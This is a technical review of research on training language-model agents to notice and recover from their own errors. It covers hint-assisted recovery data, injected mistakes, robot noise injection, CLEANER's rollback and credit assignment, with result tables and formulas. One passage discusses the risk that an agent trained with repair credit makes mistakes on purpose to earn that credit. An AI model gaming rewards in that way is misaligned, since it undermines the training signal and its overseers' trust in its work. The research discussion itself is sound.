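Most of the agents' own errors were misjudgments rather than execution errors such as clicking the wrong button or mistyping a value. One agent counted nine award categories in a document that listed ten, and ordered nine trophies. Another waited 96 times because it thought a command was still running, when the command had never reached the terminal. People who know what they want seldom make such mistakes.

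The older datasets also leave little time for an error to spread. In AgentNet, an error becomes visible within one step, and in GUI-Reflection, a correction follows immediately. A student trained on them would mostly practice fixing visible slips, which agents already repair fairly well. Keeping the mistakes in such data would therefore give the student little practice in recovering from the errors where it needs practice most.

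### Hints that disappear before training

Even the best agents rarely recover from hidden errors, so successful recoveries are hard to collect. Hu and colleagues solved this by giving hints about the error to Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the model they wanted to train, when it took over failed runs from all six agents. The first hint identified the wrong step. If eight attempts failed, a second hint added the observation that conflicted with that step. After eight more failures, a third hint also named the affected data. If that didn't work either, a stronger teacher got one attempt with the third hint.

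The first continuation to pass the final check became a training example, after the researchers removed the hint and any text that came from it. The student learned to produce the recovery from only the task and the flawed history. The researchers collected 8,577 examples and recorded about 3,350 attempts by the teacher, so at least 60 percent of the recoveries must have come from the student itself. It could evidently make many of the repairs once it knew what was wrong.

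The checks miss some wrong values. The researchers tested them by deliberately altering intermediate values, and about a third of the alterations went undetected before the weakest tasks were discarded. Some of the "verified" recoveries may therefore leave part of an error in place.

As in *RS-Claw-Evolution*, the student then has to learn actions without the hint that prompted them. This is reasonable if the history contains a clue, such as a total that doesn't match. If there is no clue, the student can at best learn a general habit of checking earlier work.

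Choudhury and Sodhi tested how much such hidden information a teacher should use. In their method, LEAP, a teacher corrects the student's failed runs while seeing facts that the student can't see, such as where the mug is. The teacher must turn these facts into advice the student could follow without them. For example, it may say that mugs are usually on shelves, but not that this one is on shelf 3. The resulting bound is

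$$\frac{J(\pi)}{T} \;\ge\; \frac{J(\pi^E)}{T} - H(\pi^E)\,\bigl[\epsilon(\pi^E,T)+\gamma(N)\bigr]$$

where J is now total reward, so higher is better. The informed teacher is π^E, and H(π^E) measures how much a departure from its actions can cost, like u in DAgger's bound. The term ε is the gap between the teacher's actions and the nearest that any student could come without the hidden facts, and γ(N) is a learning error that shrinks over N rounds. More information improves the teacher's own performance, which raises the first term, but it also widens the gap ε.

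On household tasks in a text world, the student succeeded 73.1 percent of the time when its teacher used very little hidden information, 91 percent when the teacher used a moderate amount, and 5.2 percent when it used the most. The last figure is the clearest evidence so far that corrections can make a student fail if they depend on information the student never receives. This was an extreme case, but a cleaned trajectory has the same flaw if it depends on many deleted error messages.

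When the teacher had a well-chosen amount of hidden information, an 8-billion-parameter student improved from 65.7 to 91.8 percent on unfamiliar household tasks. The teacher, GPT-4o, scored only 65.7 percent without that information. The student still reached 82.1 percent when the informed teacher was a copy of itself, so a stronger teacher isn't always necessary.

### Recovery runs against ordinary successes

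In its comparison most relevant to cleaning, *CUA-Recovery* tests three versions of the same model: one with no further training, one trained on successful runs of the same tasks, and one trained on the recovery runs. Hu and colleagues matched the two training sets by number of tokens, so the recovery runs had no advantage in quantity.

The first two results columns show how often each model noticed an inherited error and how often it then completed the task in at least one of three attempts, both averaged over the six takeover points. The other two columns show success from a fresh start, on the tasks the researchers used to build their longer ones (MyPCBench) and on live websites (Odysseys).

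| Training | Noticed the error | Completed the task after it | MyPCBench | Odysseys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.9% | 0.2% | 9.2% | 24.1% |
| Successful runs | 23.6% | 0.3% | 13.8% | 28.4% |
| Recovery runs | 35.2% | 1.9% | 24.5% | 34.9% |

Training on recovery runs raised awareness of errors by 15.3 points, about four times as much as training on successful runs did. It also improved ordinary work far more. On MyPCBench tasks begun from a fresh start, the gain was 15.3 points with recovery runs and 4.6 with successful runs. On Odysseys, which lies outside the training environment, the gains were 10.8 and 4.3 points. These gains are the best evidence that training on recoveries can raise overall task success as well as scores on a recovery test.

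The experiment may not be direct evidence against cleaning, because many of the successful runs probably contained small mistakes that the agent repaired, as did most of the successful command-line runs annotated by Zhao and colleagues. The paper's appendix says only that the successful runs started from a clean state, meaning without an inherited error. The experiment therefore compares recoveries from serious, long-hidden errors with ordinary successes. If ordinary successes already teach some recovery, removing their mistakes could do more harm than this table suggests, but nobody trained a student on successful runs with the mistakes removed.

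The two training sets may also differ in difficulty. The ordinary successes come only from tasks that an agent completed unaided, while the recoveries come from failed attempts that were corrected with the help of hints. Hard tasks could therefore be more common in the recovery set. Comparisons between successful and failed runs have the same problem.

The rise in awareness could mean that the student learned to question any history, whether or not it contained an error. A language model judged whether the agent's reasoning expressed doubt about the earlier work, and every history in the test contained an error, so constant doubt would score well. Hu and colleagues could check by giving the agents histories without errors and counting false alarms. Frequent false alarms would waste turns, so the better results from a fresh start suggest that they are not a serious problem.

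The table also bears on whether training destroys an existing skill. Awareness of errors rose by 3.7 points after training on successful runs. This training thus did little to improve the model's ability to notice errors, but it did not erase that ability. Training on a set with every mistake removed might have a different effect.

Complete recovery remained rare even after training on recoveries. The trained model completed 4.7 percent of tasks when it took over right after the root cause, and none when it took over 20 or more steps later. It did better on other agents' failures, perhaps because those agents had done more of the work correctly. On Kimi-K3's failures, it completed 16.6 percent when it took over right after the root cause, compared with 11.6 percent for Kimi-K3 itself, but it completed fewer than Kimi-K3 at later takeover points.

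### Practice from failed runs

*ReTerm* adds reinforcement learning to recovery training for command-line agents. It first fine-tunes the student on a teacher's repairs of runs that the student had finished and failed. Those failures become less typical as the student improves, so the reinforcement learning stage saves new ones as they occur. The student tries to repair each new failure 16 times, and the attempts that complete the task earn a reward. Each update combines eight ordinary tasks with two repair tasks.

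On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the 9-billion-parameter student scored 20.2 percent before training and 25.8 percent after fine-tuning on repairs. It scored 28.0 percent with ordinary reinforcement learning and 34.8 percent with reinforcement learning that included repair tasks, a difference of six of the 89 tasks. The version with repair tasks also recovered more often from each of five types of error, but its recovery rate exceeded 32 percent only for misused commands.

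The student always gets a short message that its previous attempt failed, both when it trains on the teacher's repairs and when it practices making its own. It therefore learns to diagnose and repair failures that the message points out, not to detect them itself. The benchmark gives no such message, so some of what the student learned must carry over to tasks without one. Some of the improvement may also have nothing to do with recovery, since the student's score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition with no environment to repair, rose from 73.3 to 93.3 percent.

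*Agent-R* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains an agent on its own mistakes without a stronger teacher. The agent, based on Llama-3.1-8B, explores many continuations of the same task, some good and some bad. It then reads each bad run and finds the first step it recognizes as wrong. The software cuts the run there, adds a sentence admitting the mistake, and attaches a good run that began from the same point. In later rounds of training, the agent gets better at spotting errors, so the cut comes earlier in the run.

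They also tested recovery directly. They took runs that the original model had failed completely, cut them off at random points, and had differently trained models continue them. The scores below, on a scale from 0 to 100, are averages over online shopping, simulated science experiments and a crafting game.

| Training | Score when continuing failed runs |
|---|---|
| The model's own runs with full marks | 10.84 |
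| Failed runs with a good run attached at the end | 35.67 |
| Failed runs cut at the first recognized error | 46.75 |

The model trained only on top-scoring runs could hardly recover from mistakes, and in the crafting game it never did. Yuan and colleagues note that even those runs may contain repeated or useless actions. Training on successes failed to teach recovery here, but the test doesn't include the original Llama model, so we don't know whether the training made the model worse at recovering.

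The good part of each attached run comes from a run in which the mistake never happened, so its observations don't show the mistake's effects. If an agent wastes a material in the crafting game, the material is back as soon as the agent admits the error. This does little harm in online shopping, where an agent can usually go back and search again, but it matters for agents whose actions have lasting effects. An agent trained this way would learn to apologize for overwriting a file and then carry on as though the file were still there.

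## Injecting mistakes on purpose

Collecting a student's own mistakes takes many runs, and someone then has to find where each run went wrong. Writing a mistake and its repair into a correct run takes less work, and it also suits developers whose demonstrations never contained mistakes. Robotics researchers were injecting errors long before anyone did so for language-model agents. Their robots actually made the injected mistakes, whereas most of the agent data described here contains mistakes that exist only as text.

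### Noise in the demonstrator's controls

In *DART*, Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017) had a person steer a robot and added random noise to each command before the robot carried it out, so the person had to correct the result. The recordings therefore contain small errors and their corrections. The robot trains on the commands the person gave, not the noisy ones, so it does not learn to imitate the noise.

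The noise should resemble the errors the robot will make once it acts alone. Let J be the robot's total disagreement with the demonstrator over T steps, with at most 1 per step. Laskey and colleagues show that

$$\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{noisy}}[J]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{robot}}[J]\,\bigr| \;\le\; T\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{robot}}\,\|\,p_{\text{noisy}})}$$

The left side is the difference between how much the robot disagrees with the demonstrator on the noisy demonstrations and how much it disagrees on its own runs. This difference is the harm done by covariate shift. The right side shrinks as the demonstrations and the robot's runs become more alike. Without noise, a demonstrator that always acts the same way in a given state never takes the robot's mistaken actions, so the divergence is infinite and the bound is useless.

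For an agent that chooses among K discrete actions, the best noise rate has a simple form. Suppose the learner disagrees with the demonstrator at d of T steps, and noise replaces the demonstrator's action with a random other one at rate ε. The rate that makes the learner's choices most probable maximizes

$$d\,\log\frac{\varepsilon}{K-1} + (T-d)\,\log(1-\varepsilon)$$

and the answer is ε = d/T. In other words, the demonstrator should err as often as the learner does. The learner's error rate is unknown until it has trained, so DART estimates it from a first batch of demonstrations and can then scale the noise up, since a robot usually errs more on its own.

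In the main physical test, a Toyota robot had to push objects aside to reach a mustard bottle in a cupboard. Four people each gave 10 ordinary demonstrations and then 30 more with each method. The robot succeeded 49 percent of the time after plain behavior cloning and 79 percent after DART with three times the estimated noise. With six times the estimated noise, it succeeded 72 percent of the time, perhaps because so much noise made the robot hard to steer.

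Further tests on simulated walking robots suggest that the amount of noise matters more than its direction. Noise in random directions worked about as well as DART's if its total size was right, and far worse if it was much too large or too small.

### Robots that fail for real

Some robotics teams still inject errors. Wu and colleagues describe a 2025 driving system that learned only from correct driving and drifted until it straddled the lane boundary. Its developers fixed this by randomly shifting the camera's position during training and teaching the system to steer back, much as Pomerleau had done for ALVINN.

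Others collect recoveries from failures the robot gets into by itself. *RaC* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) first trains a robot on ordinary demonstrations, then has a person watch it work. When the robot seems about to fail, the person takes over, moves it back to a familiar position, and completes the current part of the task. The recording ends there, because the person's help would lead to later situations unlike those the robot reaches alone.

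Going back to a starting position is often easier to learn than finishing from an awkward one, even though it seems wasteful. A robot hanging a shirt can start from many positions, but the hanger fits into the collar in very few. Once the robot can reliably return to a starting position, it can try again.

Ordinary demonstrations contain little recovery from mistakes. *RaC* found a return to an earlier state in only 3.7 percent of episodes in a 1 percent sample of DROID, a widely used collection of robot demonstrations. With 5 hours of training data, the *RaC* robot hung a shirt in 78.3 percent of 60 trials. An earlier system needed about 89 hours to reach 75 percent on a similar task. The two systems differ in more than their data, but when both methods were tested on the same robot, *RaC* needed at most half as much data as training on full demonstrations.

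The team considered having people stage failures but rejected the idea. They argued that a policy's mistakes depend on the policy, so staged failures may not match the mistakes it would make. This is plausible, but they did not test it by training a robot on staged failures.

### Breaking a correct tool-call sequence

For language-model agents, staging a failure can be as simple as editing a log. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Failure makes the agent stronger*, start from correct conversations and break them in one of four ways: calling tools in the wrong order, repeating a call, leaving out a needed call, or corrupting a call's arguments. Their instructions for leaving out a call are as follows:

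1. Pick any tool call except the last, and delete it together with its reply.
2. Empty the arguments of the next call.
3. Replace that call's reply with an error about missing arguments.
4. Insert a short reflection on what went wrong, followed by the deleted call and its original reply.
5. Add the next call again, this time with its original arguments and reply.

Suppose a clean version of the Alice run looks up her user number, requests her orders with it, and reports the delivery date. Leaving out the lookup gives this run:

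| Agent's action | Reply | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| `get_orders()` | Error: missing required arguments | Injected |
| Reflection that the lookup is missing, then `find_user("Alice")` | 123 | New reflection; original call and reply |
| `get_orders(123)` | 9 May | Original |
| Report 9 May | None | Original |

The student reads the broken call and the error as part of its history. It then learns by reinforcement learning, with rewards for writing a reflection similar to the reference and for making exactly the right calls. (The paper's main text defines a missing call differently, as using another tool in place of the needed one.)

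The method takes little work. A language model drafts the reflections, and two people edited about 5,000 of them in 18 days. The correct call comes from the original conversation, so nobody has to write it. But the mistake is unusual, because a real agent that skipped the lookup would probably pass Alice's name, as in the original Alice run, rather than nothing. And because no tool runs, the mistake has no side effects for the agent to clean up.

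Su and colleagues tested three models on about 1,000 further broken conversations, and on multi-turn BFCL tasks, which contain no injected errors.

| Model | Repaired in one try | Repaired within five tries | BFCL tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, before | 0.7% | 6.8% | 5.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, after | 4.7% | 26.4% | 7.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, before | 2.4% | 8.0% | 11.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, after | 9.3% | 11.4% | 14.9% |
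| Qwen3-4B, before | 9.6% | 10.6% | 16.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, after | 14.9% | 19.5% | 20.8% |

All three models improved on both tests. The gain on BFCL is more interesting because the models face only their own errors there. For Qwen3-4B, the gain is 36 of 800 conversations. But the baseline models had no further training, so practice at making correct tool calls could have produced the same gain. A fair control would train on the same conversations without the injected errors. The repair rates also remain low, considering that the test errors come from the same four recipes as the training errors.

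### When the tool is at fault

*PALADIN* (Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues, 2025) injects tool failures instead of mistakes by the agent, such as a server timing out, returning garbled data, or refusing access. Software cuts each run at the first error, and GPT-5 writes a recovery from that point, guided by a list of more than 55 kinds of failure and suitable responses. For example, the agent should wait and try again if a service is overloaded, but stop and report the problem if its access key is invalid. The full dataset has over 50,000 runs, 80 percent with failures and 20 percent without.

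Training adds a second term to the usual loss:

$$L = L_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda L_{\text{rec}}$$

L_rec is the same loss computed only over text marked as recovery in the data, so a word in a recovery counts 1 + λ times as much as a word elsewhere. Loss masking instead reduces the weight on mistakes.

When the trained agent encounters an error during use, software also looks up the most similar failure on the list and supplies the recommended response. The table shows the share of injected failures that agents recovered from.

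| Agent | Gemma 3 | Qwen2.5-14B | AM-Thinking | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 23.8% | 37.7% | 49.9% | 21.8% |
| Trained on successful runs | 32.8% | 33.5% | 51.4% | 49.2% |
| PALADIN without the lookup | 61.4% | 73.3% | 81.2% | 48.6% |
| PALADIN | 89.7% | 94.7% | 96.1% | 79.8% |

The row without the lookup is the best measure of what the models learned. In that row, three models recovered far more often than after training on successful runs, but Llama did no better. The second row also gives some evidence on whether training on successful runs destroys an existing skill. Only Qwen's recovery rate fell, by 4 points, while Llama's more than doubled. However, the successful runs may still have contained failed steps.

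The highest rates probably overstate how well the method works. GPT-5 wrote the training recoveries, simulated the tools during the tests, and graded the results against guidelines on how an agent should respond, so an agent trained on GPT-5's recoveries has an advantage. Vuddanti and colleagues also claim that the skill extends to kinds of failure not on the list, but their scores for this match those of the main test, so it is unclear whether they measured it separately.

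Their most useful finding for designing such data, reported without figures, is that models trained on injected failures without the written recoveries tended to retry once and seldom switched tools or changed plans. The models evidently needed training examples of good responses to errors as well as the errors themselves.

A tool failure is also easier to recover from than a mistake. The agent did nothing wrong, so it has no false belief to correct and usually nothing to undo. Learning to wait for a busy server will not teach an agent how to recover after it turns on roaming for the wrong phone line.

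### An error that leaves the next step unchanged

*Agentic-DPO* uses injected mistakes as data augmentation. Its main method trains a student to prefer the expert's action over a wrong action that the student would be likely to choose in the same situation. Some training histories also contain an injected wrong call and its error message just before the expert's action. The software adds a remark that the previous call failed and leaves the expert's action unchanged.

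The wrong call always uses a real tool from the same task, but a student can do well by ignoring the failure, as in the earlier product-lookup example. The paper tests whether these histories help by removing only them, only a second kind of augmentation that renames tools and reformats calls, or both. The table shows accuracy on the StableToolBench questions, averaged over three training runs. The "altered" versions have, for example, renamed tools, shuffled arguments or irrelevant extra tools.

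| Training | Qwen3.5-2B, original | Qwen3.5-2B, altered | Gemma3-4B, original | Gemma3-4B, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 90.9% | 85.5% | 76.5% | 72.8% |
| Without injected mistakes | 89.2% | 78.5% | 76.1% | 65.3% |
| Without renaming and reformatting | 88.5% | 75.3% | 75.8% | 61.2% |
| Without either | 88.0% | 76.6% | 74.4% | 64.0% |

Injecting mistakes barely changed scores on the original questions but raised scores on the altered ones by 7.0 and 7.5 points. This is an improvement in robustness but not in recovery, because none of the alterations is an error the agent has to repair. The gain probably comes from varied histories teaching a student to rely less on superficial features of its input.

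Even this benefit appeared only when the injected mistakes were combined with renaming and reformatting. Students that had the injected mistakes alone scored slightly lower on the altered questions than students with neither kind of augmentation. What the experiment compared is also somewhat unclear, because an appendix's list of the augmentations used for this benchmark omits the injected mistakes.

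The method already has a better source of mistakes in the wrong actions it samples from the student at each step, but it uses them only as actions to avoid. Running one of them and recording how the expert gets out of the resulting situation would give examples of recovery from errors the student is prone to make. But this would require a working environment, which the method is designed to do without.

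### From injected errors to natural ones

In all three agent datasets, an error message immediately follows the injected failure, so students mostly practice on visible errors. *CUA-Recovery* found the same weakness in older training sets.

Wu and colleagues' experiments with small models suggest that a more realistic injector might not be enough. They replaced a correct step with a wrong one, added a fixed sentence admitting the mistake, and then gave the correct step. The wrong steps closely resembled the models' own mistakes. For 70 percent of the arithmetic errors that Qwen2.5 made, the injector had more than a 15 percent chance of producing exactly the same wrong text at that point.

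The skill still transferred poorly. On multiplication, Gemma 3 recognized 83 percent of injected errors but only 20 percent of those made by a copy trained on clean solutions. Qwen2.5 recognized more of both kinds (100 and 78 percent), but its correction rate fell from 99 to 40 percent. It often flagged a mistake and then repeated the same wrong step.

Wu and colleagues attribute the failure to the context in which errors occur. Possibly this is because an injected error usually falls on a step the model could have done correctly, so the model can notice it by comparing it with its own answer, whereas a natural error occurs where the model's own answer is wrong. For example, a model that computes 7 × 8 as 54 will not flag 54 as a mistake, however many wrong products it has seen in training. This explanation is an inference and may be incomplete, since the failure persisted even where checking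 a step is much easier than producing it.

Agents have an advantage over these models because their environment can signal that something went wrong. An error message is equally informative whether the agent or a data engineer caused the error, so training on injected errors should transfer better to mistakes that produce a message than to silent ones, which the agent has to detect by questioning its own earlier judgment. None of these agent projects tests this by training one student on injected errors and another on natural ones, then restarting both from the same natural mistakes.

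DART suggests a compromise. Its noise moves a real robot, so the consequences are real even though the error is artificial. The equivalent for an agent would be to replace one of the teacher's actions with a wrong one, run it, and let the teacher deal with the result. Some of these mistakes would produce no error message, and some would damage files. The turn-by-turn mixing in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* comes close to this, with the student's actions serving as the noise.

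### How much error to inject

DART's rule of matching the learner's error rate gives a rough starting point for how often to inject mistakes. For Qwen3-8B, the error rates Li and Cai measured would mean injecting a mistake in about one step in six on BFCL-v3 and one in three or four on τ²-bench. The rule is only a guide because DART assumes the demonstrator can correct every error, and getting a third of the steps wrong could easily make an agent's task impossible.

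Agent developers have so far chosen how many mistakes to inject without much evidence. PALADIN puts failures in 80 percent of its runs and reports no results for other proportions. Wu and colleagues put errors in 20 percent of their examples, and more elaborate ways of placing them did not help. Giving extra weight to recognizing and correcting errors did not help either, which casts some doubt on the similar term in PALADIN's loss. Much higher error rates kept helping in Ye and colleagues' synthetic arithmetic, but false starts did no damage there.

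### Learning to err

A student that always sees a mistake before a correction might learn to make the mistake first. Most of these methods guard against this by not training the student to produce the mistake. DART trains on the demonstrator's intended command, Wu and colleagues mask the wrong step, and Su and colleagues put it in the input history. Even without masking, Ye and colleagues' models made far fewer false starts than their training data contained.

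Needless correction is harder to rule out, since a student trained this way may come to doubt steps that were right. Su and colleagues penalize reflecting when there is nothing to reflect on, but the penalty can seldom apply because nearly all their training examples contain an error. Wu and colleagues did not count needless corrections. Their models' final accuracy stayed about the same or rose by up to roughly 10 percent after training on injected errors, so any harm from needless corrections did not outweigh the benefits. As with *CUA-Recovery*, the missing test is a count of how often the model sees an error in a correct history.

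As training progressed in *RaC*, the robots succeeded more often, and their successful runs contained more recoveries. They may have been rescuing attempts that would once have failed, or relying on second attempts where a more careful first one would have worked. The final success rate can't show which happened. Relying on second attempts takes a shirt-hanging robot a few extra seconds, but the same habit in an agent that sends payments could do lasting harm, even if the agent completed more tasks.

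## Experiments in which removing mistakes helped

An agent that makes fewer mistakes has less need to repair them, and several projects have raised task success by removing mistakes from trajectories. The best evidence comes from *CLEANER*, in which Xu and colleagues train small models to solve mathematics, science and programming problems by writing Python code. They use reinforcement learning, where rewarding a right answer can also reward the mistakes that came before it.

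### How a right answer rewards a wrong step

For each question, the model makes a group of 16 attempts. An attempt earns a reward R of 1 if its final answer is right and −1 if it is wrong. Every action in attempt i then gets the same credit, called its advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu_R}{\sigma_R + \delta}$$

Here μ_R and σ_R are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and δ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If half the attempts succeed, every action in a successful attempt gets a credit of about +1 and every action in a failed one gets about −1. In the Alice run, the wrong call and its correction would get the same credit.

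Xu and colleagues' conclusion that training reinforces mistakes is true of a single successful run, but less so of the whole group. Suppose half of an agent's 16 attempts succeed, but only two of the six in which it makes the wrong call do. If each success is given a credit of +1 and each failure −1, the credits for the wrong call add up to −2, so training discourages it. In general, outcome rewards discourage a mistake to the extent that it lowers the chance of success.

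The argument for cleaning is strongest when mistakes are easy to repair. If three of the six attempts succeed, the credits cancel out and the model gets no training signal to make the right call the first time. Replacing the wrong call with the right one provides that signal. Cleaning may also reduce noise, since credits cancel only on average and a bad call can easily get net positive credit by chance in a group of 16.

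The same crude credit also punishes good steps in failed runs. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) shows that the total credit for tool calls in a group with both right and wrong answers is

$$C_{\text{tool}} = \frac{M\sigma}{N}\left(\bar m^{+} - \bar m^{-}\right)$$

where M is the number of turns, N the number of tokens in the training loss, and σ the spread of rewards over turns. The last two terms are the average amounts of tool-call text per turn in correct and incorrect runs. If incorrect runs contain more of it, training discourages tool calls on balance, even when most runs succeed. Agents often call a tool again after a failed call, and they retry more in runs that end with a wrong answer. A retry that works can therefore still count against the agent, so outcome rewards may weaken recovery even when nobody cleans the data.

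### Rolling back to before the error

*CLEANER* edits each run while the model is still working on it:

1. When a piece of code fails, the software puts the failure in a temporary history.
2. The model reads the error and writes new reasoning and new code. It has up to three attempts.
3. Once the code runs, the software rates its similarity to the failed code from 0 to 1.
4. If the similarity is at least 0.5, a shallow replacement keeps the original reasoning and swaps in the corrected code.
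5. If the similarity is lower, a deep replacement drops the failed turn entirely. It keeps the corrected code and the reasoning that the model wrote after the error.
6. The run continues from the edited history.

Correcting a misspelled variable name would normally lead to a shallow replacement, while switching from an equation solver to a brute-force search would lead to a deep one. The similarity check stops a plan to use the solver from appearing in the record with code that does something else. But deep replacement can leave remarks about an error that is no longer there, because the model wrote its reasoning in response to that error.

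The edit also changes the probabilities that training needs. Reinforcement learning algorithms of this kind compare how likely an action is under the current model and under the version that produced the run. For corrected code c′ that follows history h and reasoning r, the ratio is

$$\rho = \frac{\pi_\theta(c' \mid h, r)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(c' \mid h, r)}$$

Suppose the model had a 60 percent chance of writing the corrected code after reading the error message, but only a 5 percent chance without it. Using 60 percent in the denominator would give a ratio of 0.08 before the model had changed. Xu and colleagues therefore recompute the old probability using the edited history, so the ratio starts at 1.

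Recomputing makes the ratio consistent, but the edited run is still not one the model would have produced. Without the error message, the model would have written this code only 5 percent of the time, yet the edited run includes it every time a rollback finds it. In effect, the model is trained to write, without seeing the error message, code that it wrote after reading the message. This may be why the model learns quickly with this method. The method should work well if the model could have worked out the correction without the message, as with a misspelled variable. If the correction depends on a fact found only in the message, such as a free port number, the method trains the model to guess.

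### The gains and what they depend on

Xu and colleagues compare *CLEANER* with a baseline that has the same training and Python tool but no rollback. The table shows average accuracy on two years of the AIME mathematics competition, GPQA (graduate-level science questions), and version 6 of LiveCodeBench (programming problems).

| Benchmark | 4B, baseline | 4B, CLEANER | 7B, baseline | 7B, CLEANER |
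|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 66.7% | 72.7% | 40.2% | 44.6% |
| AIME 2025 | 59.4% | 67.1% | 27.3% | 31.0% |
| GPQA | 56.9% | 60.2% | 35.9% | 40.0% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 26.6% | 26.8% | 13.0% | 13.1% |

Both models improved on mathematics and science, although each AIME set has only 30 problems, so the 4B model's gains amount to about two problems per set. Scores on version 6 of LiveCodeBench hardly changed, but the 4B model rose from 49.5 to 54.9 percent on the full collection. On AIME 2025, the share of problems the 4B model solved at least once in 16 attempts stayed at 84 percent, so its gain there came from more reliably solving problems it could already solve.

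Cleaning may speed up learning without raising the level a model can eventually reach. DemyAgent-4B, a model from another project, started from the same released model and trained without rollback for 750 steps, three times as many as *CLEANER*. It scored 72.6 percent on AIME 2024 and 70.0 percent on AIME 2025. The two training recipes may differ in other ways, so a better test would train the matched baseline for longer.

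The *CLEANER* scores in the table also reflect some help during the test, because the software kept rolling back the model's errors. Xu and colleagues also report results with this rollback turned off. The next table gives accuracy on AIME 2024 and then AIME 2025.

| Training of the 4B model | No rollback in the test | Rollback in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Without rollback | 66.7%, 59.4% | Not reported |
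| With rollback | 72.1%, 64.6% | 72.7%, 67.1% |

Most of the gain remained when the test was run without rollback, so the model had learned something from the cleaned runs and was not just relying on the software. Training still raised scores by 5.4 and 5.2 points on the two AIME sets and by 2.9 points on GPQA, but it brought no gain on LiveCodeBench v6.

The result also depends on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training update. At half the rate, *CLEANER* scored 64.2 percent on AIME 2025 and the baseline 63.3 percent, a gain of only 0.9 points, compared with 3.9 points on AIME 2024. The lower-rate scores probably include rollback during the test, since the higher-rate scores listed beside them do. At the higher rate, this rollback added 2.5 points on AIME 2025, so at the lower rate the cleaned training may have added nothing on that set.

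With each method at its better rate, which is the fairer comparison, *CLEANER* leads by 5.8 points on AIME 2024 and 3.8 on AIME 2025. The higher rate hurt the baseline on AIME 2025 but helped *CLEANER* on both sets, which suggests that rollback works partly by keeping fast training stable. When Xu and colleagues introduced rollback at step 200 of an unstable baseline run, accuracy rose by 5.2 points on AIME 2024 and 1.0 on AIME 2025, but remained below that of a model trained with rollback from the start.

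### Whether the cleaned model can still recover

With rollback off, the *CLEANER* model's errors stayed in its context during the test, and it still scored well. This rules out a loss of recovery skill large enough to lower accuracy much on these problems. A smaller loss is still possible, because a model that rarely makes errors can score well even if it handles them poorly. Xu and colleagues did not start the baseline and the cleaned model from the same failed code, which would have measured recovery directly.

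They left 30 percent of the 7B model's runs unedited as a precaution, but they report no 7B model trained only on edited runs, so it is unclear whether the precaution was necessary. They describe no such mixture for the 4B model.

Xu and colleagues also tried using the deleted mistakes as negative examples, training the model to prefer each corrected call to the failed one. This made the model slightly better at repairing code but did not raise overall success, and it eventually caused training to collapse. They suspect that penalizing the call without the reasoning behind it separated the model's reasoning from its actions.

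### Fixing the credit without deleting the mistake

Rollback is one of several ways to address the credit problem. *rStar2-Agent* (2025), an earlier project, selects attempts instead of editing them. It generates twice as many attempts as it needs, then favors successful ones with few tool errors and samples failed ones at random. Xu and colleagues object to the added time, since generating attempts usually takes more than 80 percent of the running time in this kind of training.

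Other methods keep the mistakes in the history and change only how steps are credited. *Of Errors and Echoes* (Diao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to decide which steps deserve blame. In one example, a shopping agent selects the wrong item, checks its stock, keeps using it after the mismatch becomes visible, and then switches to the right item. The first and third steps share the penalty. The second gets none of its own, because the agent could not yet have known about the problem. The fourth earns credit for the repair, limited to a fixed fraction of the penalty for the original error so that the agent cannot gain by making mistakes in order to fix them.

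On τ²-bench, an 8-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 9.51 points higher than one trained on final rewards alone, and 2.77 points higher than one penalized only for its first error. The benchmark consists of customer-service tasks in which actions change stored data, so it is closer to the situations where recovery matters than AIME problems are. But Diao and colleagues did not compare their method with deleting mistakes. Removing the limit on repair credit lowered scores less than removing any other part of the method, so the worry that a model will make mistakes to earn credit for repairing them may matter little in practice.

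*Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly gives extra credit to a useful correction but never to the bad action before it. *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (2026) departs furthest from cleaning, since it takes failed tool calls from the model's recent attempts, adds an error message, and trains the model to correct them. The credit problem is a reason to treat a mistake and its repair differently, and these projects show that developers can do so without deleting either.

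### Deleting failures while the agent runs

Cleaning may help partly because it makes the history shorter and less confusing, even without training. *PRUNETIR* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests this with released models that write Python code to solve problems. When a model fixes a failed call, the software deletes the failed attempts and keeps the successful one. If two further attempts also fail, the software deletes all the failed attempts and restarts the model from before the error. If that happens twice in a row, it tells the model to work without running code for a while.

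The table adds these rules one at a time for Qwen3-8B. BeyondAIME is a set of 100 harder problems.

| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| No changes | 62.1% | 51.9% | 31.0% |
| Delete failures once fixed | 64.5% | 52.9% | 31.9% |
| Also start again when stuck | 69.6% | 58.8% | 35.5% |
| Also work by hand after repeated failure | 72.7% | 60.9% | 35.4% |

Deleting repaired failures added only 2.4, 1.0 and 0.9 points. Most of the gain came from abandoning failed repairs, which fits the finding by Qin and colleagues that, on short tasks, starting over can work better than going back. The unmodified model often got badly stuck, using all 50 turns in at least 5% of runs.

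The full method also processed about 38 percent more text in total, even though it kept a shorter history. A simple alternative, taking the most common answer from three separate attempts, used even more text and scored 73.3, 56.7 and 35.0 percent. Fresh attempts therefore explain much of the improvement, and the clean history explains at most a small part.

Zhang and colleagues found that a model repeated fewer errors, not more, when the record of its earlier errors was deleted. After the model had fixed a name error (using a variable that does not exist), the average number of further name errors on AIME 2024 fell from 0.33 to 0.15. Repeated syntax errors fell from 0.60 to 0.13. But the model also made fewer tool calls, 4.2 instead of 7.7, so it had fewer chances to err. If the counts are averages per problem, syntax errors per call fell by nearly half or more on all three benchmarks, while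 name errors per call fell slightly on one and rose on the other two. Deletion may therefore help with only some kinds of error.

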